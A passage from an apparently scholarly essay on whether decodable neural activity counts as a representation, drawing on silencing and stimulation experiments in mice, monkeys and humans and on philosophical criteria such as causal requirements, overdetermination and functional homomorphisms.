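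In other mice, a laser silenced one of 52 sites, chosen at random from trial to trial. When both screens showed equally strong patches, silencing visual cortex on one side shifted choices away from the patch on the opposite side by 35%, and silencing secondary motor cortex shifted them by 22%. Across sites, the size of this bias closely followed how well the presence of a patch could be decoded there. How well movement could be decoded at a site did not similarly predict the effect of silencing it. Silencing primary motor cortex did not make the mice more likely to keep the wheel still, although it reduced the peak speed of their turns by about 21%.

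A brief laser pulse in visual cortex impaired performance only if it came no later than 130 milliseconds after the patches appeared. In the secondary motor cortex, a pulse impaired performance if it came between 52 and 174 milliseconds after they appeared. Both periods ended at roughly the time when the patches were easiest to decode from that area.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues then tried to predict the effects of silencing from recordings alone. Let V be activity in visual cortex and M activity in the secondary motor cortex, with L and R marking the left and right hemispheres. They modelled the evidence for a left choice as

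Z_L = α + v₁V_R + v₂V_L + m₁M_R + m₂M_L

and used a matching equation for Z_R. The larger Z_L is, the more likely the mouse is to choose left rather than hold still:

P(left) / P(still) = exp(Z_L)

The experimenters fitted the weights to the recordings and the mice's choices, without using the silencing data. The weight v₁ was positive and v₂ was negative, so activity in visual cortex on one side favoured one answer and counted against the other. Both frontal weights were positive, so activity there favoured both answers over holding still, but one more than the other.

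To predict the effect of silencing an area, they set its activity to zero in the model. The model predicted that silencing either area would make mice miss more patches, but that only silencing visual cortex would make them turn the wrong way more often. The results of a further experiment resembled these predictions. A regression on recordings could easily give a large weight to activity that copies the information but has no effect on behaviour, but the model would then predict an effect of silencing that didn't occur.

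The study therefore gives good evidence that the two areas' information about the patches mattered, but weaker evidence that the movement signals did not. Zatka-Haas and colleagues acknowledge that other areas might have compensated, or that the signals might matter together even though no single site does. The activity in primary motor cortex might also control details of the paw's movement that their cameras missed.

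### One feature in two formats

Two areas can both supply information about a feature but contribute to behaviour differently. Ruff and colleagues could decode the direction of motion from both MT and prefrontal cortex, but the two areas combined direction with reward information differently. In MT, direction and reward affected separate patterns of activity, so a decoder could read either one without information about the other. In prefrontal cortex the patterns overlapped, and the same activity could correspond to different directions depending on where on the screen rewards were high.

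Ruff and colleagues built an artificial neural network with one module in each of these two formats, and used it to predict the effects of stimulation. They then stimulated each area in monkeys that reported direction by looking at a point on a ring. Suppose the dots move at 0° and the stimulated neurons prefer 90°. Stimulating MT made the monkeys report a direction in between, such as 45°. Stimulating prefrontal cortex made them report either about 0° or about 90° on each trial. The network had predicted both results.

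Most tasks would not have revealed this difference. If a monkey reports 0° and 90° equally often, its average report is 45°, the same as if it had reported 45° every time. If it can answer only "up" or "down", either kind of stimulation will make one answer more common.

The effect of stimulating MT did not depend much on where the larger rewards were, whereas stimulating prefrontal cortex had a much greater effect when they lay in the neurons' preferred direction. Weakening the motion increased the effects in both areas but did not make them more alike, so the difference was probably not due only to the strength of the current relative to the motion. In both areas, the effects followed the stimulated neurons' preferences, so both supply information about direction by the standard in the table above. MT's contribution looks more like evidence about the dots' motion, and prefrontal cortex's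 more like a proposed answer.

### Illusory faces

Researchers have stimulated the human fusiform face area in a few patients who had electrodes in place for medical reasons. In 2017, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues described a man with electrodes along the underside of the temporal lobe. Some sites responded strongly to faces, and a nearby site responded more to colour. When the researchers stimulated the face sites while he looked at various objects, he reported seeing an illusory face. Stimulating colour sites made him report rainbows. Both times, he said the object itself looked the same.

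The effects matched what the sites responded to, as in MT. The study also bears on decoding, because fMRI studies had found information about objects other than faces in the fusiform face area. If the area's activity contributed to seeing those objects, one might have expected stimulation to change how they looked. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, summarize the study as showing that decodable information in this area is causally irrelevant to behaviour. That summary is too broad, since the information about faces seems to be highly relevant. The evidence is limited even for other objects, because it comes from one patient, and a current that excites thousands of face-responsive neurons at once may not reproduce the subtle patterns that distinguish a shoe from a chair.

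### Choosing neurons by their tuning

Electrical stimulation works best where neurons with similar preferences are close together, as they are in MT. In much of the mouse brain, neurons with different preferences are intermixed. Experimenters can now make neurons sensitive to light, watch their activity through a microscope, and activate selected neurons with a laser.

Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, did this in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in movement and learning. Mice pushed or pulled on a fixed joystick. The experimenters fitted a linear decoder to distinguish pushes from pulls, and selected the 4 to 11 neurons with the largest weights for each action. When a mouse began to push or pull, the laser activated its "push" neurons or its "pull" neurons for a tenth of a second, or activated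 neither.

Activating the "pull" neurons during a pull made the mouse pull harder, but activating the "push" neurons during a pull did not. The reverse was true during pushes. If the striatum only made whatever the mouse was doing more vigorous, activating either group should have had the same effect. The neurons' weights in a decoder thus predicted which action they would strengthen, which connects decoding with causation unusually closely. But unlike the motion of the dots, which MT activity doesn't cause, the feature here is an action that the neurons help to produce, so their activity may correspond to pushing partly because it causes pushing.

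Each whisker has its own column of neurons in the part of the mouse's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues (2024, *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III*) trained mice to compare the frequencies of vibrations applied to two neighbouring whiskers. Silencing the column for one whisker shifted the mice's comparisons in the predicted direction. Silencing can therefore also test whether an effect follows tuning, if the experimenter can separately silence neurons with different preferences.

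In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020), by contrast, mice learned to respond whenever a laser activated 100 or 200 neurons in the same part of the cortex. The experimenters chose neurons that contained the light-sensitive protein, regardless of what they responded to, and did not target the same neurons each day. The mice detected the stimulation reliably, which shows that the brain can learn to use activity in these neurons, but not that it normally uses this activity as information about any particular feature of the world.

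Stimulating even carefully chosen neurons may have no measurable effect on behaviour. In *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior*, Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues (2025) trained mice to tell rough from smooth sandpaper with their whiskers. On each trial, a decoder used the activity of texture-responsive neurons to predict whether the mouse would answer correctly. When it predicted a mistake, the researchers sometimes used a laser to activate neurons that responded more strongly to the texture present. When it predicted a correct answer, they sometimes activated neurons that responded more strongly to the other texture. Stimulation shifted the decoder's output, but the researchers saw no change in the mice's choices.

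The experiment shows that stimulation can shift a decoder's output without changing an animal's choice. The mice may not have been using these neurons for the task. The stimulation may also have come too late, since the mice had already been touching the sandpaper for well over a second. Or it may have affected too few neurons, because the output of a decoder reading a small group could shift a great deal while most of the activity that guided the choice stayed the same.

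The effect of stimulation can also depend on the animal's state. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024) describes stimulating groups of about 20 neurons with the same preferred orientation in the primary visual cortex of mice. When the mice were more engaged in the task, stimulation helped them detect faint patterns with that orientation and made them worse at detecting strong ones. When they were less engaged, it had no reliable effect. Averaging over all trials could have hidden these opposite effects, and someone who tested only strong patterns might have concluded that the neurons interfered with detection.

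### What positive and null results can show

If stimulating or silencing an area changes behaviour, that area might be responsible, but the intervention might also have affected other areas. An electric current can excite fibres that reach the site from other areas and so activate those areas too. Muscimol avoids part of this problem because it affects cell bodies and not fibres passing through. But silencing an area can still disturb others that depend on its input, even if the area plays no specific part in the task. Precise timing and specific effects help to rule this out. For instance, Zatka-Haas and colleagues doubt that silencing the secondary motor cortex impaired performance by disturbing visual cortex, because it did the most harm about 50 milliseconds after silencing visual cortex had stopped having an effect.

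Artificial activity may also be unlike anything the brain produces. Electrical current makes neurons fire together that would normally fire at different times, and an animal's response to such a pattern may reveal little about how it uses ordinary ones. Researchers can check how natural the evoked activity is. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) describes a decoder trained only on responses to striped patterns of four orientations. The decoder could also classify the activity evoked by using a laser to stimulate groups of neurons with the same preferred orientation while the mouse saw nothing. This suggests that the evoked activity at least partly resembled a response to the real pattern.

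A result that matches the neurons' tuning is harder to attribute to side effects. Unnatural activity or damage to a neighbouring area might well impair performance, but neither would be likely to make monkeys answer "up" when one site is stimulated and "down" when another is, according to the direction each site's neurons prefer. Stray current could still activate other neurons with the same preference. The experiment would then show that such direction signals matter, but not exactly which neurons supply them.

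Null results are harder to interpret. Silencing an area may have no effect because the area does nothing for the task, but also because some relevant neurons remained active, other neurons compensated, or the experimenters measured the wrong behaviour. Compensation can happen quickly, as it did in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys. A null result is stronger evidence if the same intervention affects another task, as it did for Katz and colleagues, and if the experimenters analyse the first trials separately. It is stronger still if the statistics exclude all but small effects. Without such checks, finding no significant effect of silencing an area gives little reason to believe that the animal doesn't use the area's information.

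Silencing one area at a time can also be misleading because the effect depends on what the other areas are doing. Suppose two neurons send signals of strength x₁ and x₂ to a third, whose output levels off as its input grows:

output = tanh(x₁ + x₂)

If both signals are 0.5, the output is 0.76, and silencing one neuron reduces it to 0.46. If both signals are 2, the output is almost 1, and silencing one reduces it only to 0.96. The neurons are four times as active in the second case, but silencing one has less than an eighth of the effect.

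Fakhar and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It is the average change in output when the neuron is added to the others, taken over every possible order of adding the neurons. The neurons' contributions sum to the whole output. In one example, each neuron contributes 0.38 when the signals are weak and 0.50 when they are strong. Contribution grows with activity, but much less than the activity does, because of what happens downstream.

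They applied the method to an artificial network trained to predict a chaotic series of numbers. A unit's activity was often a poor guide to its contribution. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, yet it contributed considerably to the output because later connections greatly transformed its signal. Some of the mismatch follows from how contribution is defined, since a unit whose signal doubles downstream contributes twice its activity even if the two rise and fall together. The network is also much simpler than a brain and was not performing an animal's task. But the result shows that activity and contribution can differ in an ordinary network where the experimenter can record every unit perfectly.

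The method can require silencing tens of thousands of different combinations of units, which is practical in a simulation but not in an animal. Zatka-Haas and colleagues suggest a more modest step for the cortex, silencing several areas at once.

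## Hard cases for the causal requirement

If several areas can do the same job, silencing them one at a time may wrongly suggest that none of them matters. The brain also seems to represent some things that the animal never acts on. Some events, such as strokes, change behaviour without seeming to represent anything. What a causal requirement implies about these cases depends on its wording.

### Three versions of the requirement

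The narrowest version of the causal requirement is that the neural state must affect the animal's current overt behaviour. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) comes close to this, since it defines a neural response as functional if it causes a behavioural response. Pohl and colleagues also accept effects on later neural processing.

The potential-effect version requires only that the state would affect behaviour in suitable circumstances, but it is hard to say which circumstances are suitable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map that someone uses to find their way. The map carries information about which ink was available at the factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the person does nothing that concerns ink. A historian of printing could use the same map to learn about the ink, so if every possible user and purpose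 counted, the map would represent the ink after all. A reasonable limit is to count only circumstances the animal could meet with its brain wired as it is now, without learning anything new.

The function version requires the state to have the function of informing some downstream process, even when it is not doing so. Evolution or learning can give the state this function, as in Shea's theory. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the function depends on the subsystems that use the state as well as on the state's causes.

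The table shows whether each case meets each version as worded.

| Case | Affects behaviour now | Would affect behaviour in suitable circumstances | Has the function of informing a downstream process |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two areas that drive a choice together, where either is enough | Yes, unless removing it alone must make a difference | Yes | Yes |
| A backup area that takes over only if another fails | No | Yes | Yes, if evolution or learning made it a backup |
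| A memory that the person never acts on | No | Yes | Yes |
| An abandoned plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| A memorised foreign phrase, as a record of its sound | Only while the person recites it | Yes | Yes |
| The same phrase, as a record of its meaning | No | Only if learning the language counts | Not yet |
| An early visual state that later stages correct | Yes, indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| A response to texture, as a representation of mass | Yes, if the person is judging mass | Yes | Only if informing judgements of mass is its function |
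| A stroke or random noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visual activity in blindsight | Yes, when the person responds | Yes | Yes |

### Two copies of the same information

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause had to be something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock would have helped to break the bottle, because the other would have broken it anyway.

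The same thing can happen with neural information. Suppose that areas A and B each signal +1 when dots move up and −1 when they move down, and that silencing an area sets its signal to 0. An animal answers "up" if the sum of the signals is positive, answers "down" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. Silencing either area alone leaves the other's signal, which is enough for the right answer, so the animal guesses only when both are silenced.

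The table compares this brain with two others. In one, B is a backup that guides the choice only when A is silent. In the other, B is an inert copy.

| Intervention | Choice follows A + B | B is a backup for A | B is an inert copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% correct | 100% | 100% |
| Silence A | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Silence B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Silence both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Make B signal the wrong direction | 50% | 100% | 100% |

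A simple necessity test, which silences each area alone, would wrongly suggest that neither area matters in the first two brains. Once A is silent, silencing B as well reduces accuracy from 100% to 50% in those two brains, but makes no further difference where B is inert. An area can contribute if silencing some set of other areas would make it necessary, which is never true of an inert copy.

Silencing alone still can't distinguish the first two brains, because both give the same results whichever combination of areas is silenced. Making B signal the wrong direction does distinguish them, because it confuses an animal whose choice depends on the sum but has no effect if B is only a backup. The distinction matters for the current-effect version because a backup contributes nothing on an ordinary trial.

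Testing combinations of brain areas is difficult in practice because there are so many. The mouse's upcoming choice was decodable from 172 areas in the brain-wide map, which gives 14,706 possible pairs alone. Researchers also cannot assume that every circuit contains neurons that can substitute for one another. In the simulated circuits of *ApproxBrain* (2026), several different subsets of neurons could each be enough to produce a behaviour, and ranking neurons one by one failed to find those subsets. In a simulated circuit for walking, however, each of three interneurons was necessary and none could replace another.

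Passing a necessity test is not enough either because, as with the lesions of MT, it leaves open whether the area supplies the information or supports the task in some other way. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019) criticises neuroscientists for often calling a region a cause when they have shown only that it is necessary.

### Duplicate signals in real brains

The two sides of a mouse's frontal cortex can hold duplicate signals. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and then lick left or right. They recorded from a frontal area called ALM in both hemispheres, and could predict the lick direction from activity in either one. Briefly silencing one hemisphere during the wait reduced the share of correct choices only from 83.9%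 to 77.3%. Silencing both eliminated the difference in activity between left and right trials. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, had found that this activity recovered after they silenced one hemisphere but not after they silenced both. When they cut the fibres connecting the hemispheres, each could maintain the activity alone.

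However, Chen and colleagues found that in some mice, each hemisphere kept its signal while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished the signal in the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had choice signals in both hemispheres, but only the left could maintain its signal alone. They also recovered less well when the experimenters silenced the hemisphere that drove the other. The asymmetry depended partly on training. The mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When the experimenters trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the asymmetry reversed.

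A second copy may also develop because of the experiment. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, silencing the secondary motor cortex on one side at first delayed eye movements towards the opposite side, from an average of 0.89 seconds to 1.69. After about four days, silencing that side no longer had a clear effect (0.59 seconds without silencing and 0.83 with it). Silencing both sides then brought the delay back, from an average of 0.45 seconds to 1.27. The other hemisphere had apparently taken over. Someone who saw only the later results might conclude that the two sides had been duplicates from the start.

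When silencing a brain area has no measurable effect on how well an animal tells stimuli apart, the reason is often unclear. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that mice could still tell stimuli apart with either of two motor areas silenced during a delay. Silencing both areas generally had larger effects than silencing one, which could mean that they duplicate each other or that other areas compensate quickly. In *A cortico-collicular pathway for motor planning in a memory-dependent perceptual decision task*, silencing one side biased choices but did not measurably change their sensitivity to the stimulus. Silencing a frontal area's connections to the superior colliculus on both sides did reduce this sensitivity. The two sides might duplicate each other, but a strong bias can also hide a small loss of sensitivity.

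Suppose an experimenter has established that populations A and B are duplicates. Baker, Lansdell and Kording argue that if either of two parallel populations can drive the behaviour, it is hard to say that each is *the* representation. They would either treat both as parts of one representation or deny that the activity has a specific enough role to count as a representation. The second option seems too strict. If two notebooks contain the same phone number, each contains it, even though we could lose either one and still have the number.

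Whether to speak of two representations or one with two parts may be mostly a matter of wording. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes redundancy, in which overlapping elements fail together, from degeneracy, in which they respond differently to a disturbance. If areas A and B were degenerate in this sense, however, that would be a good reason to speak of two representations.

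### Memories, abandoned plans and phrases without meaning

Someone may keep a phone number in mind but never dial it. On the current-effect version, that person's brain does not represent the number, but it seems odd that this should depend on whether they make a call. The other two versions avoid this result, because the memory would guide the person's fingers if they dialled, and the function of memory is to keep information for such occasions.

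Abandoned plans are another hard case. Suppose a monkey prepares to reach for a target on the left but then gets a cue to reach right instead. The activity that specified the leftward reach never moves the arm to the left. It might delay the rightward reach, but that isn't the movement it specified.

Experimenters can test whether a monkey's planning activity would have affected a reach that was cancelled. After the monkey has planned a reach, they use a cue to confirm the plan on a random half of the trials and cancel it on the rest. If changing the planning activity changes the reach on confirmed trials, the same activity probably could have affected the reach on cancelled trials too, because the monkey couldn't know which kind of trial it was on until the cue arrived.

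Baker and colleagues describe a harder case, in which someone memorises a foreign phrase by its sound without knowing what it means. As they learn the language, the stored pattern begins to help them respond to the phrase's meaning. Baker and colleagues think a concept of representation based on potential usefulness suits the early stage better than one based on causal effects.

But the stored pattern corresponds to both the sound of the phrase and its meaning, and it can meet the causal requirement for one without meeting it for the other. The person can recite the phrase and recognise it when they hear it, so the pattern already represents the sound under both the potential-effect and function versions of the requirement. It doesn't yet represent the meaning, because nothing in the person's brain could use it to respond to what the phrase means.

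The potential-effect version would be far too easy to meet if we avoided this conclusion by letting "suitable circumstances" include future lessons. Mice can learn to respond when a laser activates cortical neurons, even if those neurons were chosen without regard to which stimuli they respond to. With enough training, then, an animal could probably learn to use a great deal of neural activity that it now ignores. It seems better to say that the person has stored something that could later represent the meaning. Researchers who study learning will still want to know about such states.

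### Early stages and inferred features

In *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, Brooke-Wilson (2019) argues that correlation plus an effect on behaviour is a poor test of representation because it misses some real representations and accepts some false ones. The studies he has in mind usually link decoding accuracy to performance from trial to trial, but he intends his objections to apply to behavioural causation too.

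The causal requirement misses some representations from early stages of perception. A person standing 20 metres away casts an image half as tall on the retina as the same person at 10 metres, yet doesn't look half as tall. The visual system presumably represents the size of the image at some stage and then corrects for distance. People have little access to the uncorrected size, so a researcher looking for judgements that depend directly on it might find none. Brooke-Wilson mentions the geometry of faces as another example. He adds that even information available to a person may not affect their answer if they attend to something else or choose a different strategy.

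This is a serious problem for a test that relies on what people can report, but less so for a requirement that allows indirect effects. For small angles, an object's height is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it covers, measured in radians. At 10 metres, an angle of 0.18 gives

10 × 0.18 = 1.8 metres

If an experimenter changed the early state so that it signalled 0.20, the person would judge the height to be 2.0 metres. The early state therefore affects behaviour, although the person can't report the angle. Its correspondence with image size also helps to explain why judgements of height are usually right. For the causal-explanatory criterion to include such states, "behaviour concerning the feature" has to cover behaviour that depends on the feature through later stages. An early state that fed into no later process that could affect behaviour would still fail the criterion,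 but it is hard to see what it would contribute to vision.

The test can wrongly count neural activity as representing a feature. Suppose, for example, as Brooke-Wilson does, that the visual system represents texture but not mass. A person asked which of two objects is heavier sees that one looks rocky and the other papery, and infers that the rocky one is probably heavier. A decoder could predict mass from the person's visual activity, and would tend to be right when the person was. Changing the visual system's response to texture would also change the person's answer. A researcher might conclude that the visual system represents mass, although the person inferred it later from texture.

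The three versions don't prevent this mistake by themselves, because the response to texture affects judgements of mass, and would whenever someone relied on it. The function version does better if the response serves many tasks, such as recognising materials and deciding how to grip them, because its correspondence with texture then explains success across all of them. If the response had only ever been useful for judging mass, "heavy" would be a reasonable reading, just as "ripe" was for the apple-eater.

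Varying the two features independently, for instance with painted foam rocks, would expose the mistake. Brooke-Wilson points out that this is harder for abstract features like mass, which the brain has to infer from many simpler features.

### Functional homomorphisms

Brooke-Wilson's alternative draws on a theory developed by Randy Gallistel and Adam King. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure. Let f assign a brain state to each thing in some part of the world. Let ∘ be a way of combining those things, and • a way of combining brain states. Then f is a homomorphism if, for any x and y,

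f(x ∘ y) = f(x) • f(y)

*Learning and Representation* (Gallistel, 2017) uses the example of dead reckoning, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements. Suppose an insect's brain adds 10 units of some signal for every metre the insect walks away from its nest. If the insect walks 3 metres and then 4 more, its brain adds 30 units and then 40, which makes 70, the right total for 7 metres. Addition in the brain thus matches movement in the world. If the total leaked away over time, the match would fail, because the brain would represent the insect as getting closer to home while it sat still.

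Brooke-Wilson calls a homomorphism functional if causal processes connect the things in the world to the brain states, and if the relations on each side are causal or constitutive. In the world, the shape of a face, its orientation and the lighting together produce an image. A brain with a state for each of these causes could combine the states to predict the image, and also work backwards from an image to the shape. On this theory, a state represents mass because of how it interacts with states for volume, speed and stability, and what it leads the brain to expect, such as how deeply a falling object will dent a pillow. Brooke-Wilson therefore recommends decoding several related features and predictions, rather than mass alone.

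This handles the texture example better than a single judgement of mass does. Suppose someone sees a rocky-looking object land on a pillow and barely dent it. A state that represents mass should change, along with the person's expectations about what the object will do when it hits something else, while a state that represents texture should stay the same. But the person might have revised their estimate of the mass by conscious reasoning, so the experimenter would still have to show that the changing state belonged to the visual system.

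Inert copies are a harder case for the theory. The insect could have a second group of neurons that receives the same movement signals and adds them up correctly, but whose output goes nowhere. The equation would hold for these neurons, and causal processes would connect them to the insect's movements. They would therefore seem to meet Brooke-Wilson's definition, although the insect would find its nest equally well without them. A researcher could also decode speed, direction and position from them, which is the kind of evidence Brooke-Wilson recommends. Decoding related features can't even show that the states for them interact. To show that, a researcher would have to change the state for mass and see whether the expected dent changed too.

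Gallistel's definition excludes the inert copy, because a homomorphism counts as functioning only if the system uses the match to guide its behaviour, as when the insect uses its record of its position to set a course for home. Brooke-Wilson seems right that a state's relations to other states help to determine what it represents, but this works better as an addition to the requirement of use than as a replacement.

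Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, also want relations inside the system to determine content. They object to basing functions on history, because the flies that a frog's ancestors ate are not in the frog's brain and so can't cause anything there. They propose that a system represents hidden structures that it infers and can be wrong about by its own standards. For example, someone who takes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty, and can discover the mistake by tasting them.

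This explains how a system could correct itself, but it makes representation much rarer. A frog that can't discover that it has snapped at a pellet would not have represented the pellet as food. The objection to history also leaves out Dretske's point that past success can explain why a neural connection exists.

### Effects without content

A stroke or random neural noise might change how a frog attacks prey. Baker and colleagues contrast this with stimulating just the right neurons to make the frog hallucinate a worm. The frog's response to the imaginary worm depends on what those neurons normally signal, whereas the stroke disrupts the attack without carrying any information about prey. The stroke still meets the current-effect and potential-effect versions of the causal requirement as worded, because it affects behaviour. Both versions need the further condition in the causal-explanatory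 criterion, that the effect occur because the state corresponds to the feature.

Noise is more complicated, because it matters where the noise enters. Suppose a frog's visual state v gives the angle of a fly, x, plus some random noise n:

v = x + n

The frog's tongue goes to the angle v. If the fly is at 10 degrees and noise adds 3 degrees to v, the tongue goes to 13 degrees and misses. The noise doesn't represent anything, since it is unrelated to the fly. But v still has the function of giving the fly's position, and it is wrong by 3 degrees. If the same noise arose in the muscles instead, v would be correct and the tongue would miss by the same amount. An observer who saw only the strike couldn't tell whether the frog had misrepresented the fly's position or had represented it correctly and aimed badly.

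A state may correspond to something and cause later events without representing it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya imagine a row of falling dominoes. The fall of the second tile reliably indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third, but it hardly seems to represent the first tile's fall. They conclude that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents. That condition isn't enough to exclude the dominoes, because someone could knock over the second tile by hand while the first stayed standing. A better reason is that the third tile falls in the same way whatever knocked over the second, and no success or failure depends on whether the first tile did it. When the frog strikes, by contrast, whether it eats depends on whether its visual state matches the fly's position.

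### Blindsight

People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess the location or movement of things there much better than chance. Visual information must be reaching the processes that produce their answers. When these people respond, the neural states that carry the information meet all three versions of the requirement, and the correspondence between those states and the stimulus explains why the guesses are so often right. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still regard these visual representations as non-conscious.

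No version of the causal requirement mentions experience, so blindsight is not a counterexample to any of them. But it does mean that we can show that a state represents a light, even by careful intervention, without showing whether the person consciously sees the light. Philosophers who explain consciousness in terms of representation therefore need a further condition. According to higher-order thought theories, for example, a mental state is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought about being in it. A state that has no effect on behaviour may still be conscious, since someone can consciously notice the colour of a passing car and never do anything about it.

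## Whether the other decodable structures also represent the feature

Suppose a monkey watches dots drift upwards and reports "up" by looking to the right. While it makes this judgement, a good enough decoder could read the direction of the dots from its retinas, V1, MT, parietal cortex and the areas that move its eyes. The brain-wide recordings in mice suggest that such spread is common. Experiments that stimulated or silenced MT give good evidence that monkeys use the direction signals there, but people who accept that evidence still disagree about whether the other structures also represent direction.

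Some hold that only the structures that drive the judgement represent the direction. Others think that several structures represent it because each uses it for a different purpose, or that the representation is a pattern spread over many areas. Still others say the answer depends on what one is trying to explain.

### Only the structures that drive the judgement

At the strictest of the three levels that Baker and colleagues describe, a state represents direction only if it affects the answer, and any other state just carries information about direction. The best reason to accept this view is that a state that doesn't affect the answer can't be part of its explanation.

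This view favours MT, but it doesn't exclude the stages before it. The judgement depends on signals from the retinas, and the monkey would make mistakes if those signals stopped corresponding to the motion. The retinas therefore meet the causal-explanatory criterion, even though many of their cells respond to local contrast and not to direction. Suppose two retinal cells respond to neighbouring points, one just above the other. Dots moving up excite the cell for the lower point first, and dots moving down excite it second. If each cell fires equally often in both cases, only the order of firing indicates the direction.

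*Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) calls information more implicit the more computation it takes to extract. If it seems odd to say that the retinas represent direction, we could say that they represent it implicitly, while single neurons in MT represent it explicitly.

In the 2021 version of their account, Baker, Lansdell and Kording proposed a narrower criterion, which requires a representation to play its causal role exclusively, so that removing it blocks the behaviour it enables. They worried that activity in an area could track a feature, and blocking that activity could prevent the behaviour, without the area representing that feature. The area might represent something more general or more specific, form one part of a larger representation, or act as a relay that represents nothing in particular.

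They therefore asked researchers to describe the area's distinctive role in a specific mechanism and to rule out other candidates. This requires knowing what the rest of the nervous system is doing, so they looked to animals small enough for whole-brain imaging, such as zebrafish larvae.

The criterion is too strong if it means that the behaviour must be impossible without the area. A monkey that lost all of MT on one side partly recovered its ability to judge motion, so MT would fail the criterion. The retinas would pass, because a monkey without them can't judge visual motion at all. The criterion was meant to give nearly the opposite result.

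The exclusivity requirement works better as a demand for a distinctive role. MT neurons push the monkey's answer towards the direction they prefer, whereas the retinas supply information about every visual feature for every visual task. But if a second area developed the same connections and effects as MT, MT's role would no longer be distinctive, even though nothing in MT had changed. Failing the requirement is therefore a poor reason to deny that MT represents direction, though it is a good reason to hesitate before calling MT *the* representation of direction.

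### A different use for each structure

Besides choosing an answer, the monkey's brain may use the direction of the dots to keep the eyes steady, to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, or to learn from the outcome. A structure that contributes to any of these functions uses the information, even if silencing it doesn't change the answer. The case for this view is that a laboratory judgement is a small part of what a brain does with information about motion. Baker and colleagues also accept that one state can have several uses and so several correct descriptions.

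Structures with different uses may also represent different things. Thomson and Piccinini distinguish indicative representations, which concern how things are, from imperative ones, which concern what is to be done. A state is an indicative representation of a fact if a system has the function of producing that state so that it carries information about the fact and can guide behaviour accordingly. It is an imperative representation if the system has the function of producing it to bring something about.

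On these definitions, a state in MT might mean "the dots are moving up", which is correct if they are. A state in the eye-movement areas might mean "look right", which the monkey fulfils by looking right. Since the task requires the monkey to look right when the dots move up, an experimenter could decode the direction of the dots from the eye-movement areas even if those areas represented only the movement of the eyes.

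Experimenters can separate stimulus signals from movement signals by changing the rule that links stimulus to movement. In one experiment that Thomson and Piccinini describe, monkeys had to remember where a spot had appeared and then look either at that place or in the opposite direction. In the prefrontal cortex, 59% of neurons stored the spot's location, while 25% were tuned to the movement. A single area can therefore contain both kinds of signal.

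The brain can use information about a movement without using it to produce the movement, as it does with copies of motor commands. When the eyes jump to a new target, the image sweeps across the retina, yet the world seems to stay still. In the superior colliculus, neurons in the deeper layers command eye movements, while neurons in the upper layers respond to moving things and become less active during an eye movement. This drop in activity happens even in the dark or when a drug has paralysed the eye muscles, so the command itself must cause it. An experimenter who blocked only the copy of the command might see the eyes move normally and wrongly conclude that the copy had no use.

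Some electric fish use such copies in a more elaborate way. They emit electrical pulses and detect objects from distortions in the surrounding field. A copy of the command to emit a pulse produces a negative image of the sensation the pulse usually causes, and this cancels the sensation. When experimenters distorted the field after every pulse, the fish learned to cancel the distortion within minutes.

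Thomson and Piccinini say that these copies inherit the imperative content of the original commands. This fits their definition poorly, because the copies don't have the function of causing the movement. It seems more natural to say that the copies indicate that a command has been sent.

Claims about other uses need evidence too, because it is easy to imagine a use for almost any signal. Suppose a monkey could finish each trial by taking either a small certain reward or a larger one that it would get only if its answer was right. If silencing part of the parietal cortex left its answers unchanged, but made it choose the certain reward just as often after clear motion as after weak motion, that area would probably be helping to judge confidence. Silencing an area that mattered only for learning should have an effect while the monkey was learning a rule, but not afterwards. Without results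 like these, an area where direction is decodable might still hold only a copy of the signal that the brain doesn't use.

### A pattern spread over many areas

In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues against dividing the brain into parts that each represent something different. The view he opposes, which he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", holds that each content in an algorithm has its own physical part of the brain, and that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal relation between those parts. Burnston finds both claims in Shea's theory, although he accepts much of the rest of it.

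His main evidence is a 2013 experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, in which monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of dots, depending on a cue. Most of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of the motion, the colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. Such a population can carry motion in one pattern of activity and colour in another, even if no neuron is devoted to either feature.

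The experimenters treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They used principal component analysis to find the patterns of joint activity that account for most of the variation, and kept 12 of them. In the resulting 12-dimensional space, they identified one axis each for motion, colour, cue and choice. On motion trials, both motion and colour moved the point, but only motion consistently moved it along the choice axis towards one answer. On colour trials, only colour consistently moved it along the choice axis.

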